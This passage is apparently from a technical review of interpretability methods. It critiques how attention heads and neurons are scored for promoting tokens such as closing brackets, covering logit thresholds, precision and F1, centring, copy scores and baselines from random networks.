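The scores described so far measure only which tokens a component favours. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) instead measure where in the prompt a head's support for the correct token comes from. They hide a sentence containing a fact in a long text, then ask the model a question whose answer it must infer from that sentence. They split each head's contribution to the correct token's logit by position in the prompt. The head's score is the total contribution from the hidden sentence minus the total from an average stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text.

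They illustrate this with made-up figures for a head in Qwen3-8B. The answer is the name "Yuki", and the hidden sentence takes up 12 of the 3,000 tokens. Those 12 tokens add 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", while the other 2,988 add 58.3 in total. Scaled down to 12 tokens, that total becomes 58.3 × 12 / 2,988 = 0.23, so the head scores 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47 on this prompt. Without the scaling, the rest of the text would outweigh the hidden sentence just because it is longer.

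This comparison cancels support that is equally strong everywhere, such as a general tendency to write common words. But it doesn't include any distractors, so a head that used the hidden sentence to raise every personal name by the same amount would score as well as one that raised only "Yuki". Raising every name equally would not change the logit difference between two names.

When Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B by making their attention independent of the text's content, a measure of overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. This is good evidence that the top heads matter as a group.

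One objection is that removing any heads that support the correct token would lower its logit, wherever that support comes from. To test this, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 lowest-scoring heads, which they interpret as supporting the answer mainly from elsewhere in the text. Performance stayed near its normal level. This control is weaker than it looks, because a head can also get a negative score by using the hidden sentence to push the correct token down, and disabling such a head shouldn't hurt performance.

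A tester could combine the two kinds of comparison. In the bracket task, they could calculate L30H0's margin only from the unclosed function name it mainly attends to. This would show whether L30H0's preference for the right number of brackets comes from that name or from other parts of the line.

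## Second criterion: the correct token must reach a share of the highest score

A head can rank the four bracket tokens perfectly while giving much higher scores to words that have nothing to do with brackets. Rai and colleagues therefore use a second rule, which compares a token's score with the component's highest score over the whole vocabulary. In place of the correct token and the distractors, it takes one target token and a threshold τ (tau) between 0 and 1. The steps are:

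1. Multiply the output by the unembedding matrix to get the component logits.
2. Find the highest component logit in the vocabulary.
3. If the target's logit is at least τ times the highest one, return true. The component promotes the token.
4. Otherwise, return false.

Rai and colleagues set τ to 0.5, so a token has to reach half of the component's highest score.

The invented head from the first criterion scored the four tokens −0.4, 1.9, 2.3 and 2.1 on a prompt that needs three brackets. If its highest score for any token is 3, the threshold is half of that, 1.5, and the head promotes `))`, `)))` and `))))`. If it gives "banana" a score of 9, the threshold rises to 4.5 and the head promotes none of the bracket tokens.

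A tester applies the rule to one token at a time, so a component can promote several tokens on the same prompt. Rai and colleagues call it noisy promotion when a component promotes both the correct token and a distractor.

They also describe the rule as a check on the absolute size of a token's logit, which isn't quite right, because the threshold is a share of the component's own highest score. Like the first criterion, the rule can't distinguish a strong component from a very weak one. A component that outputs zero counts as promoting every token in the vocabulary, since 0 is at least half of 0.

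### Recall, precision and F1

To measure how selective a component is, Rai and colleagues build a balanced set of prompts for each of the four bracket tokens. Half of the prompts need the token, and the other half come in equal numbers from the other three sub-tasks. They then calculate:

- **Recall:** of the prompts that need the token, the share on which the component promotes it.
- **Precision:** of the prompts on which the component promotes the token, the share that need it.
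- **F1:** 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

Write *r* for how often the component promotes the token when the prompt needs it, and *f* for how often it does so when the prompt doesn't. Because the two halves are the same size:

recall = *r*, precision = *r* / (*r* + *f*), F1 = 2*r* / (1 + *r* + *f*)

Four invented components show what the numbers mean:

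| Behaviour | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes all four tokens on every prompt | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Promotes each token on a random half of all prompts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Promotes `)` and `))` on prompts that need one or two brackets, and `)))` and `))))` on the rest | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Promotes only the correct token, on 45% of prompts | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |

The chance level for precision here is 0.5. Any component that promotes a token without regard to nesting depth will score about that, however often it promotes the token.

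F1 is a poor measure of selectivity on this set. The component in the last row never promotes a wrong token, yet it ranks below the one that promotes everything. With perfect precision and recall *r*, F1 is 2*r* / (1 + *r*), which exceeds 0.67 only if *r* is above 0.5.

That ordering depends on the mix of prompts. If the set held all four sub-tasks in equal numbers, any given token would be correct on only a quarter of the prompts. The indiscriminate component would then have a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4, and the selective one would rank first with an unchanged F1 of 0.62.

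This matters because Rai and colleagues use F1, the measure that worked best for steering, to help decide which components to strengthen. They rank components by the number of sub-tasks on which each reaches 70% accuracy, and break ties by F1. In CodeLlama-7b only 34 heads reach 70% on any sub-task, so in a list of the top 60, F1 alone determines the last 26, which could easily include an indiscriminate head. For a second task, simple arithmetic, they rank heads by recall alone, and a head that promotes every number on every prompt would get perfect recall.

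### No component had high precision

In all seven models, most heads and neurons had low recall and low precision. A few had high recall, but none had high precision, although Rai and colleagues don't put a number on "high". They conclude that the models rely on many unselective components combined, which tend to promote the correct token most but also promote wrong ones.

Most components presumably have nothing to do with brackets, so their low scores are expected. It is more interesting that even the components that do best on the first criterion lack high precision. L30H0 in CodeLlama-7b passes that criterion on almost every prompt, so if its precision isn't high, it must often also give wrong bracket tokens at least half of its highest score.

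For example, suppose a head favours closing brackets in general, adding 2 to the scores of all four tokens, and adds 1 more to the token with the correct number of brackets. The correct token then scores 3 and the others score 2. If 3 is the head's highest score, the threshold is 1.5, so the head counts as promoting all four. A head is selective under this rule only if its general preference for brackets adds less than half of its highest score.

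Some of the result may come from averaging. The published plots show each component's precision averaged over the four sub-tasks. A head that promotes `)))` exactly when it is the correct token, and never promotes the other three tokens, has a precision of 1 on one sub-task and an undefined precision (0 divided by 0) on the others. Software commonly records 0 divided by 0 as 0, which would give this perfectly selective head an average of 0.25 and place it among the low scorers. Most of the accurate heads do well on only one sub-task, so this could hide a fair amount of selectivity. Rai and colleagues don't explain how they treated these cases.

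For neurons, the architecture limits precision. Only the sign of a neuron's coefficient affects which tokens reach half of its highest score. A neuron can therefore promote one fixed set of tokens when the coefficient is positive and another when it is negative, and no token can belong to both sets. If the coefficient is positive on every prompt, the neuron either promotes a given token every time, for a precision of 0.5, or never promotes it. A neuron that promotes all four tokens does best by splitting the sub-tasks into two pairs, as in the third row of the table, so its average precision can't exceed 0.75.

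### The choice of threshold

Rai and colleagues report results only for τ = 0.5, and no later study seems to have varied it. Their finding about precision has therefore been shown only for components at that threshold.

If a component's highest score is positive, raising τ can only shorten the list of tokens it promotes. Recall can therefore fall but not rise. Precision can rise or fall, depending on whether the component loses more correct promotions or more wrong ones.

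At τ = 1, a component promotes only the token it scores highest in the whole vocabulary. L30H0 could therefore promote a distractor only by scoring it at least as high as the correct token, which the first criterion shows almost never happens. Its precision would be close to 1, provided it ever gives the correct bracket its highest score. Its recall might be low, because a token such as `);` could often score higher than the correct bracket.

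The same head can look unselective at one threshold and highly selective at another, so a better report would give precision and recall over a range of thresholds. If a head's recall stays high up to τ = 0.9 while its precision climbs, the head separates the correct token from the distractors fairly cleanly, and a threshold of 0.5 was too lenient to show it. If recall collapses before precision improves, the head really does promote distractors along with the correct token.

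### Adding a constant changes the result

More seriously, the rule depends on where zero lies on the logit scale, although the position of zero has no effect on the model's predictions. The softmax gives each token a probability of *e* raised to its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. Adding a constant *k* to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by *e*ᵏ, so the probabilities stay the same.

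The share of the highest score does change. Suppose a component's highest logit is 5 and the target's is 3:

| | Highest logit | Target's logit | Bar at τ = 0.5 | Promoted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | Yes |
| After subtracting 2 from every logit | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | No |
| After subtracting 6 from every logit | −1 | −3 | −0.5 | No |

In the last row, the highest score is negative. The threshold is half that score, which is higher than the score itself, so no token can pass.

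In general, write *M* for the highest logit and *t* for the target's. After adding *k* to both, the condition *t* + *k* ≥ τ(*M* + *k*) rearranges to:

*M* − *t* ≤ (1 − τ)(*M* + *k*)

The left side is the gap between the two tokens' scores, which the constant doesn't affect. The right side is the largest gap the rule allows, which changes with *k*. The first criterion doesn't have this problem because it uses only a gap between two scores.

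Such constants arise whenever the columns of the unembedding matrix share an offset *w*. A component with output *c* then adds the dot product of *c* and *w* to every token's score, so the constant varies across components and prompts. Trained models often have such an offset. In GPT-2 Small, the raw final logits are often negative for every token.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checks directly that adding the same vector to every class in an output matrix doesn't change predictions. It makes 100 altered versions of a small random matrix with 10 classes, each with a shared vector added (and a further change that cancels out). Over 1,000 inputs, the probabilities differed by at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. Two models could therefore agree on every prediction and still get different promotion results for the same head.

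The usual remedy is centring, which means subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary from every logit. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) proves that this leaves the softmax unchanged, because the average is the same constant for every token. It also shows that centred log-probabilities equal centred logits, so centring removes the arbitrary constant from either. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) uses the same operation to remove the one direction in logit space that has no effect on the softmax.

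Centred scores add up to zero, so the highest one can't be negative. With τ = 0.5, a component then promotes a token if the token's score is at least halfway from the vocabulary's average score to the highest. In the table's example, if the average is 2, the highest centred score is 3 and the correct token's is 1, so the token fails. If the average is −1, these scores are 6 and 4, so it passes.

A researcher can centre every component's scores at once by subtracting the average column of the unembedding matrix from each column. Common interpretability software can do this when it loads a model. Rai and colleagues' published algorithm has no centring step, but it wouldn't need one if the matrix was already centred. If the matrix wasn't centred, their recall and precision figures could be too high or too low.

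In some models, adding the same constant to every logit does change the prediction, as *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) points out. These models pass each logit *z* through *s* tanh(*z*/*s*) before the softmax, which keeps it between −*s* and *s*. With *s* = 30, logits of 20 and 10 end up about 8 apart, but adding 20 to both first leaves them only about 3 apart. Centring the logits would therefore discard information that affects the prediction. None of the seven models in the bracket study uses this function.

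Centring over the vocabulary keeps a head's general preference for closing brackets, as it should, because that preference does change the model's output.

The same ratio appears elsewhere in the study by Rai and colleagues. For comparison with their own method, they look for circuits, sets of components that can do a sub-task when everything else in the model carries activations from a different prompt. To judge a circuit, they divide the correct token's final logit by the highest final logit. They do this for the circuit, for the whole model and for a corrupted run in which the model receives the other prompt:

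faithfulness = (circuit's ratio − corrupted ratio) / (model's ratio − corrupted ratio)

They accept a circuit if its faithfulness averages at least 0.9. Suppose the model's ratio is 1, the corrupted run gives the correct token a logit of 10 when the highest is 20, and the circuit gives it 14.4 when the highest is 15. The faithfulness is (0.96 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.92, so the circuit passes. Subtracting 10 from every logit changes the three ratios to 1, 0 and 0.88, which lowers the faithfulness to 0.88, and the circuit fails.

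### Copy scores

Researchers were scoring heads against the whole vocabulary well before the bracket study, and the older scores avoid the problem of the constant. Wang and colleagues used one to check whether three heads in GPT-2 Small, the ones that favour the correct name in sentences about Mary and John, copy names in general. To do so, they:

1. took the residual stream at a name's position after the first feed-forward layer;
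2. multiplied it by the matrix that determines what the head writes, as if the head attended to that name alone;
3. applied the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to get token scores;
4. checked whether the same name was among the five highest.

The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples that pass. All three heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the two heads that lower the scores of the names they attend to, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the matrix in step 2. These heads then scored 98%, compared with an average of 12%.

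Because the score uses ranks, adding the same constant to every token's value or multiplying every value by the same positive number does not change it. The score must also be compared with those of ordinary heads. Five tokens chosen at random from GPT-2's 50,257 would include the right name about once in 10,000 tries, so a score of 15% would be far above chance but ordinary for a head in this model.

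A perfect copy score doesn't show that a head favours the correct answer. A head that copies names will copy "John" as readily as "Mary", and it is useful because it attends mostly to the right one. The copy score leaves out attention by design, so it measures what the head would write but not whether the head writes it at the right time.

Another score from 2022, the copying score for induction heads, combines several tokens in one number. Induction heads continue repeated text. After A B … A, they attend to the earlier B and raise its logit. The LessWrong post *some common confusion about induction heads* describes a definition by Olsson and colleagues that uses two scores, both measured on random tokens. Prefix matching measures whether the head attends to the right place, and copying measures how much its output raises the attended token's logit compared with those of other tokens.

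To compute the copying score, a researcher feeds the model 25 random tokens, converts the head's output into logits, subtracts the average logit and sets negative values to zero. The score compares the rise in the attended token's logit with the total rise across the tokens in the sequence. It ranges from −1, if the head raises only other tokens' logits, to 1, if it raises only the attended token's.

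The score subtracts the average, a centring step that the bracket algorithm lacks. The comparison with the total also penalises noisy promotion, since a head that raises all 25 tokens equally gets a low score. But random tokens are much easier distractors than brackets of the wrong length, so a high score here would be weak evidence that a head can tell `)))` from `))))`. The original definition sets no cut-off, and heads fall along a continuum, with one group far above chance.

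Later work changed what researchers infer from high scores on these measures. Many had thought induction heads were the main reason models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that removing induction heads hurt this ability only slightly more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task, hurt it much more. High scores can still correctly indicate what an induction head does, but they don't measure how much the model depends on it.

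### Scoring heads from their weights

The idea behind the copy score extends to other relations between words. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, scored every head in six models on 20 relations, such as country to capital or adjective to comparative, without running any prompts. For each head, they computed a table like those Elhage and colleagues used on very small models. Each row contains the scores the head would give to every token if it attended only to the row's token.

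The relation score is the share of known pairs, such as France and Paris, in which the second word's score is among the *k* highest in the first word's row. Elhelo and Geva set *k* to 10 for GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-2 (a small model from Microsoft). For copying, they set it to 1, which is stricter than the top 5 that Wang and colleagues used. They raised *k* to 25, and to 3 for copying, in the Llama-3.1 models because a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens contains more variants of each word.

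They count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%, which is much lower than the name-copying heads' 95%. They chose this threshold after trying others and comparing the results with random matrices that had the same average and spread as the real ones. In five of the six models, no random matrix passed on any relation. In the sixth, GPT-2 XL, 5 did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. Rai and colleagues offer no such comparison for τ.

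Elhelo and Geva also compared the weight-based scores with heads' outputs on real prompts, such as "This is a document about England". They counted how often the target word was among the head's *k* highest component logits, which is recall with a cutoff based on rank instead of a share of the highest score. In Llama-3.1 8B, the two scores correlated across heads at 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for country to capital, but only 0.36 for finding a word's last letter. The last correlation rose to 0.67 when they forced each head to attend only to the word itself, so some heads seem to do different things depending on the context.

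The method found all the name-copying heads known from earlier work on GPT-2 Small, plus 25 more heads in that model and 46 in GPT-2 Medium with similar functions. It also found additional functions for every head that earlier studies had labelled. A head that passes a test for one task may therefore have other functions that the test doesn't measure.

Like recall, the relation score includes no penalty for promoting the wrong word. GPT-2's list for this relation has 43 pairs, so a head that gave its ten highest scores to the same ten capital cities, whatever country it attended to, would score 10/43, or 23%, and pass without using any information about the country. In the Llama-3.1 models, with 45 pairs and *k* = 25, such a head could reach at most 56%. The best head in Llama-3.1 8B scores 49%, which is within that limit. The best head scores 87% in Llama-3.1 70B and 97% in Pythia-12b, where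 the limit is 31%, so these two heads must be matching capitals to countries to a large extent.

Comparing a head with random matrices doesn't show whether it matches each country to its own capital or raises capital cities in general, because a random matrix wouldn't be expected to favour capital cities at all. Removing the heads doesn't show this either. When Elhelo and Geva removed the top country-to-capital heads from Pythia-12b, accuracy fell from 97% to 0%, while removing random heads left it at 95%. But a model might also fail without the heads that raise capital cities in general. A simple control would be to shuffle the pairs, so that France goes with Lima and Peru with Paris, and score the heads again. A head that scores equally well on the shuffled list doesn't specifically match countries to their own capitals.

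Ranks are also less sensitive to outlier tokens than a share of the highest score. Elhelo and Geva warn that tokens with unusually long vectors can dominate a head's top scores. A single such token can double the highest logit and push every bracket below the threshold, but it takes up only one place in a ranking. However, ranks ignore how far apart the scores are. In a top-10 list, the tenth token counts as much as the first, even if its score is close to zero.

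Some recent work leaves the output out altogether. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) classifies heads by where they attend, using the ratio

selectivity = attention to the target positions / (1 / (*T* − *k*))

where *T* is the number of tokens in the context and *k* is now the number of target positions. A head needs a ratio of at least 30 to belong to a class such as induction heads, and 50 or 100 to join the set that the researchers remove in later experiments. The meaning of these thresholds depends on the length of the text. With 101 tokens and one target, a ratio of 30 takes 30% of the head's attention, but with 1,001 tokens it takes only 3%. By this formula the ratio can't exceed *T* − *k*, yet some heads reportedly reach 10 million, so the actual calculation presumably differs from the printed one.

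A screen based on attention takes little compute and doesn't depend on the logit scale. But L30H0 and L27H24 in CodeLlama-7b could both pass such a screen, because they attend to the same kind of token and differ only in what they write.

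## Consistent behaviour across contexts as evidence of a mechanism

Rai and colleagues call any component a "sound mechanism" if it reaches 70% accuracy on at least two sub-tasks. The rule does not include strength, so a component can qualify without ever meeting the second criterion for promoting a bracket token.

The table gives the number of components that reach 70% on one or more sub-tasks:

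| Model | Heads | One sub-task | Two | Three | Four | Neurons: one | Neurons: two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 155 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 384 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 235 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 720 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 365 | 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 626 | 3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 1,024 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 852 | 6 |
| Llama2-7b | 1,024 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 391 | 5 |
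| Pythia-6.9b | 1,024 | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1,893 | 2 |

Across the seven models, 17 neurons and 24 of the 5,520 heads receive the label. L30H0 in CodeLlama-7b is the only component that passes on all four sub-tasks.

### What passing on several sub-tasks rules out

The argument for the rule is that if a component ignores nesting depth, its accuracies on the four sub-tasks add up to about 100%, so it can't score well above 50% on two of them at once. Even a head that switches between `))` and `)))` depending on the three-digit number gets only about 50% on each of those two sub-tasks.

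Any threshold well above 50% would therefore work, including 70%. With 350 prompts, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, so a lucky choice of numbers won't raise a head's accuracy from 50% to 70%.

The published list of heads suggests that passing on a single sub-task is very weak evidence of a mechanism. In GPT-2 XL, about 15 heads pass on the four-bracket prompts, where the model scores 0%, and about 8 pass on the one-bracket prompts, where it scores 100%. In GPT-2 Large, 7 heads pass on four brackets, where the model scores 0%, and 2 pass on three, where it scores 88%. Rai and colleagues write that in most models the number of accurate components closely follows the model's performance, but these two models don't fit that pattern. Heads that promote `))))` whatever the prompt would pass on four brackets without helping the model choose between the tokens.

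A component that passes on two sub-tasks must respond to some difference between them, but the label implies that the component's behaviour comes from a mechanism for working out the number of brackets. A head could put `)` first when the line contains no `str` and `))` first when it contains at least one. It would get 100% on one and two brackets and 0% on three and four, which is enough for the label, but it would only be detecting whether `str` is present. At least 10 of the 24 heads pass on exactly this pair of sub-tasks.

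L30H0 is a much better candidate, because it has to favour four different tokens, each in the right context. Rai and colleagues add that it attends mainly to the first function name whose bracket is still open. They compare it with L30H2, a head in the same layer that passes on nothing. L30H2 spreads its attention across the prompt, with the largest share on the start-of-text token.

The attention pattern is weaker support than it looks. These prompts contain no closing brackets, so if "first" means leftmost, the name is `print` at every depth. The vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the vector at `print`, which comes before all the `str` calls, carries no information about how many of them follow. L30H0 would then have to get the depth from how it divides its attention or from the later tokens that receive less of it.

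### Why a neuron can pass on two sub-tasks at most

A neuron's coefficient can only keep or reverse one fixed ranking of the bracket tokens, so only the two tokens at the ends of that ranking can come first. Barring ties, the neuron's accuracy is 0% on the two sub-tasks where another token is correct. To pass both of the other sub-tasks, its coefficient must be positive on at least 70% of the prompts in one and negative on at least 70% in the other.

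In CodeLlama-7b, the coefficient of neuron L19N11 is negative on average for one bracket and positive for four. The sign must be right on at least 245 of the 350 prompts in each sub-task. A neuron with a fixed preference couldn't be right that often in each, so L19N11 responds to the prompt. But it only distinguishes the shallowest line from the deepest, and these two lines also differ most in length and in the number of times `str` appears.

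The limit also makes the label hard to interpret for neurons. A neuron scores 0% on at least two sub-tasks, no matter how well its coefficient is computed. Whether it passes one sub-task or two depends partly on which tokens rank highest and lowest in its ranking.

### How much evidence 350 prompts provide

The 350 prompts in a sub-task differ only in a three-digit number, so they give a precise estimate of how a head behaves across numbers but almost no information about how its behaviour varies with the way code is written.

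Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If *n* results come from one group and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent results. With ρ = 0.5, the 350 prompts are worth about 2, and with ρ = 1 they are worth exactly 1. Nobody has measured ρ for this task. At the upper end, each head supplies four observations in all, one per template.

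Four observations per head, for 1,024 heads, leave a lot of room for coincidence. Suppose that each head in CodeLlama-7b picked its favourite of the four tokens at random for each template and kept it for all 350 prompts. It would pass on each sub-task with probability 1/4. The chance of passing on two or more is

1 − (3/4)⁴ − 4 × (1/4) × (3/4)³ = 0.262

which comes to 268 heads. The chance of passing on all four is (1/4)⁴ = 1/256, which comes to 4 heads. At the other extreme, if every head had one fixed ranking for all the templates, all 1,024 would pass on exactly one sub-task. Neither model comes close to the published counts:

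| Heads in CodeLlama-7b that pass on | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random favourite for each template | 324 | 432 | 216 | 48 | 4 |
| Fixed ranking | 0 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Published | 990 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The 990 heads that never pass may rank different tokens highest depending on the three-digit number, or the count may include a condition that the paper doesn't state. Rai and colleagues say they dropped heads with an accuracy below 1% from their plots because there were so many. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because even a head with a fixed ranking would have three accuracies of zero.

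The sum of each head's four accuracies would be more informative. Under the rule as printed, a head that ignores depth must total about 100%, even if the tokens it favours vary. If most heads total close to 0%, the scoring probably included an extra condition, such as requiring the correct token to also rank high in the whole vocabulary. The argument about fixed preferences would still hold, because an extra condition can only turn passes into failures, which lowers the totals.

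Random favourites alone could produce four heads that pass on all four sub-tasks, so finding one such head, L30H0, among 1,024 isn't remarkable by itself. It is more remarkable given the low number of passes overall. Among heads that pass at least once, the random model predicts that about 1 in 175 will pass on all four sub-tasks, or 0.2 heads out of 34. L30H0 also has support from outside this dataset, because Miller and colleagues had already identified it using more varied prompts, some of which included closing brackets. The evidence for the six heads that pass on two sub-tasks is much weaker.

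### Following the context without following the right answer

A component may respond reliably to the context yet have no connection with the correct answer. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) show this in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, using sign errors in written mathematics. They studied five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters (Phi-4, Mistral-Small, Gemma-3, Llama-3.3 and Qwen-2.5). The models worked step by step through determinants of 4×4 matrices and through integrals that need integration by parts, which introduces a new minus sign each time it is applied.

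Agarwal and colleagues collected 1,528 sign errors from about 18,000 solutions. In one typical case, Qwen-2.5 computed every product and sum correctly but wrote a minus where the determinant expansion needed a plus, and got 323 instead of 83. A language model checked each case and kept it only if the first wrong value had the right size but the wrong sign. A second model checked that decision, and people reviewed the ambiguous cases. For comparison, the researchers took 1,725 correct signs from the same kinds of step in correct solutions.

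They then replayed each solution up to the token just before the sign and measured how much each feed-forward layer added to the difference between the logit of the sign the model wrote and the logit of the other sign. A whole layer is a much larger unit than the single heads and neurons scored in the bracket test. The method is otherwise the usual one of reading an output as scores over tokens.

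To find out what a layer does, they split the cases by the sign that the model wrote. Some layers, which they call stamps, push one sign whatever the context. A stamp for minus adds to the written sign's lead when the model writes minus and reduces it when the model writes plus. Other layers, the amplifiers, support whichever sign the model is writing. All the stamps in the study push minus, so the cases where the model wrote plus separate the two. The figures below are the average number of logits that one late layer in each model added to the plus:

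| Layer | Determinants, plus was wrong | Determinants, plus was right | Integrals, plus was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3, layer 79 | +2.99 | +3.38 | +8.93 |
| Phi-4, layer 39 | +1.56 | +2.12 | +3.89 |
| Gemma-3, layer 58 | −0.98 | +2.30 | +2.88 |
| Mistral-Small, layer 39 | −0.14 | +0.99 | +0.32 |
| Qwen-2.5, layer 75 | −0.72 | −1.02 | no cases |

Layer 79 of Llama-3.3 adds about 3 logits to a plus on the determinants, whether the plus is right or wrong. Its output follows the context closely, changing direction with the sign, but is almost the same for correct and incorrect signs. Layer 75 of Qwen-2.5 promotes minus even when the model correctly writes plus. The model still writes plus because layer 77 opposes layer 75 most strongly in those cases.

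The word "amplifier" suggests a layer that strengthens an earlier decision, but the comparison alone can't establish that. The written sign depends on the sum of all the layers' contributions, so even a layer that pushed for plus or minus at random would tend to agree with it. The study's timing data don't settle the question either. In 70 to 100% of the errors with a clear decision, depending on the model and the task, the written sign's lead peaks in the last quarter of the network, where these layers are, so they could be making the decision themselves. In either case, they push for wrong signs as well as right ones.

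The 70% rule rejects a component that always promotes the same sign (a stamp), but not one that boosts whichever sign the model already favours (an amplifier). If the prompts that need a plus form one sub-task and those that need a minus form another, a stamp scores 100% on one and 0% on the other, so it fails. An amplifier favours the right sign whenever the whole model does. In a model that is right 90% of the time on both sub-tasks, it scores about 90% on both and is labelled "sound", although it would support a wrong answer just as readily.

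The bracket study needs the same check, because a late head could pass by repeating whatever the rest of the model already favours. In CodeLlama-7b, such a head would score about as well as the model, which gets 87% on four brackets. L30H0 scores close to 100% there, so it seems to favour the right token even on prompts that the model gets wrong. This is some of the best evidence for L30H0 in the published figures, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. The model's score counts any wrong token as an error, while the head's score depends only on how it ranks four brackets. If the model's errors are mostly other tokens, such as a bracket followed by a semicolon, a head that repeats the model's preferences could still rank the right bracket above the other three.

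For most of the 24 heads, the accuracies can't rule out an echo, because the heads pass on sub-tasks where their model is also nearly perfect. Only five of the 24 pass on a sub-task where their model scores 0%, and all five are in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. One of these, L30H16 in GPT-2 XL, passes on one, two and three brackets, though the model never gets three right. A tester could repeat the check for every head by calculating its accuracy separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts the model gets wrong, as Agarwal and colleagues do with signs.

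Their results also show that a layer's label in one context may not hold in another. Layer 58 of Gemma-3 behaves as a stamp on determinants the model gets wrong, but as an amplifier on determinants it gets right and on the integrals. They couldn't classify Qwen-2.5's layers on the integrals because the model wrote a minus in all 111 cases. Without any plus signs, a stamp and an amplifier look the same, just as a head with a fixed preference looks perfect when a tester tries only one sub-task.

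### Baselines from untrained networks

A network with random weights also produces different outputs for different prompts, so showing that a head's output varies with nesting depth is not enough to show that training gave it a useful function. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this point about interpretability methods in general. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses of the time found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out the usual correction for testing many regions at once.

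The paper's example uses BERT, an early language model, with all its weights randomised. The researchers ran 300 film reviews through it and averaged its activations over each text. Some of the averages correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, at the 5% significance level. A simple classifier trained on them also predicted this with some success, although the network was untrained. The correlations were weak, and correcting for the number of tests should make them non-significant. The researchers are more worried about results that are well above chance but no better than those from a random network.

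Component accuracy could have this problem. The natural chance level for four tokens is 25%, but this is a poor guide to how many heads would reach 70% on two sub-tasks in an untrained network. A tester can find out by giving CodeLlama-7b random weights, running the same 1,400 prompts and counting the heads that get the label. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. To reach it, the trained model's count of seven heads would have to exceed the count in every random network. Rai and colleagues report no such comparison.

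Comparison with random weights is a weak test, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. The paper lists other baselines that need little computation, and two of them suit the bracket test particularly well.

The tester keeps the trained model but applies the same random rotation to each head's saved outputs before multiplying them by the unembedding matrix. The rotated outputs still differ between depths by as much as before but no longer have a learned connection to particular tokens. If many heads still pass on two sub-tasks, passing requires little more than an output that varies with depth.

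To shuffle the labels, the tester changes which token counts as correct for each sub-task. The four bracket tokens can be assigned in nine ways that give every sub-task a wrong token, and for each the tester counts the heads that reach 70% on two or more sub-tasks. Suppose the typical count in CodeLlama-7b were about seven, the same as with the right assignment. Most of the seven heads found with the right assignment would then be no more impressive than heads whose most-promoted token varies arbitrarily with depth. L30H0 would still stand out, because a head that is right on all four sub-tasks gets close to 0% under every wrong assignment.

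These baselines can show that a pattern is unlikely to arise without training or without the right pairing of prompts and tokens, but not that the computation behind it is sound. An amplifier would beat all of them because its preferences match the right answers on most prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this kind of gap as a separate type of error, in which researchers measure a different quantity from the one their claim is about.

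The paper also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. This exemption is a fair defence of using the 70% rule to choose heads for further experiments, but a weaker defence of using it to decide which heads implement a sound mechanism.

### Other seeds and other models

Consistency across models is a further kind of evidence, but it is less obvious what should stay the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Two models with the same design and the same training data, but different random starting weights, have no reason to give head 0 of layer 30 the same job. He proposes five ways in which heads in different models might correspond:

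- **Function:** they do the same thing.
- **Position:** they sit at a similar depth.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Relations:** they have similar connections to other components.
- **Configuration:** they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott regards only the first as essential for calling two heads the same. He tested the second and third on heads that attend to the previous token. He ran ten short stories through Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random starting points. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest such head. The heads' position was less regular. In the smallest model, they formed in layer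 3 for some starting points and in layer 4 for others.

Attending to the previous token is about the simplest thing a head can do, so Trott treats this as a minimum that any theory of this kind should handle. He measured only where the heads attend, which is a weaker standard of function than component accuracy because it ignores what the heads output.

When heads are compared by function, the bracket study supports a modest general claim that each of its seven models has at least one head that passes on two sub-tasks. Only one model has a head that passes on all four.

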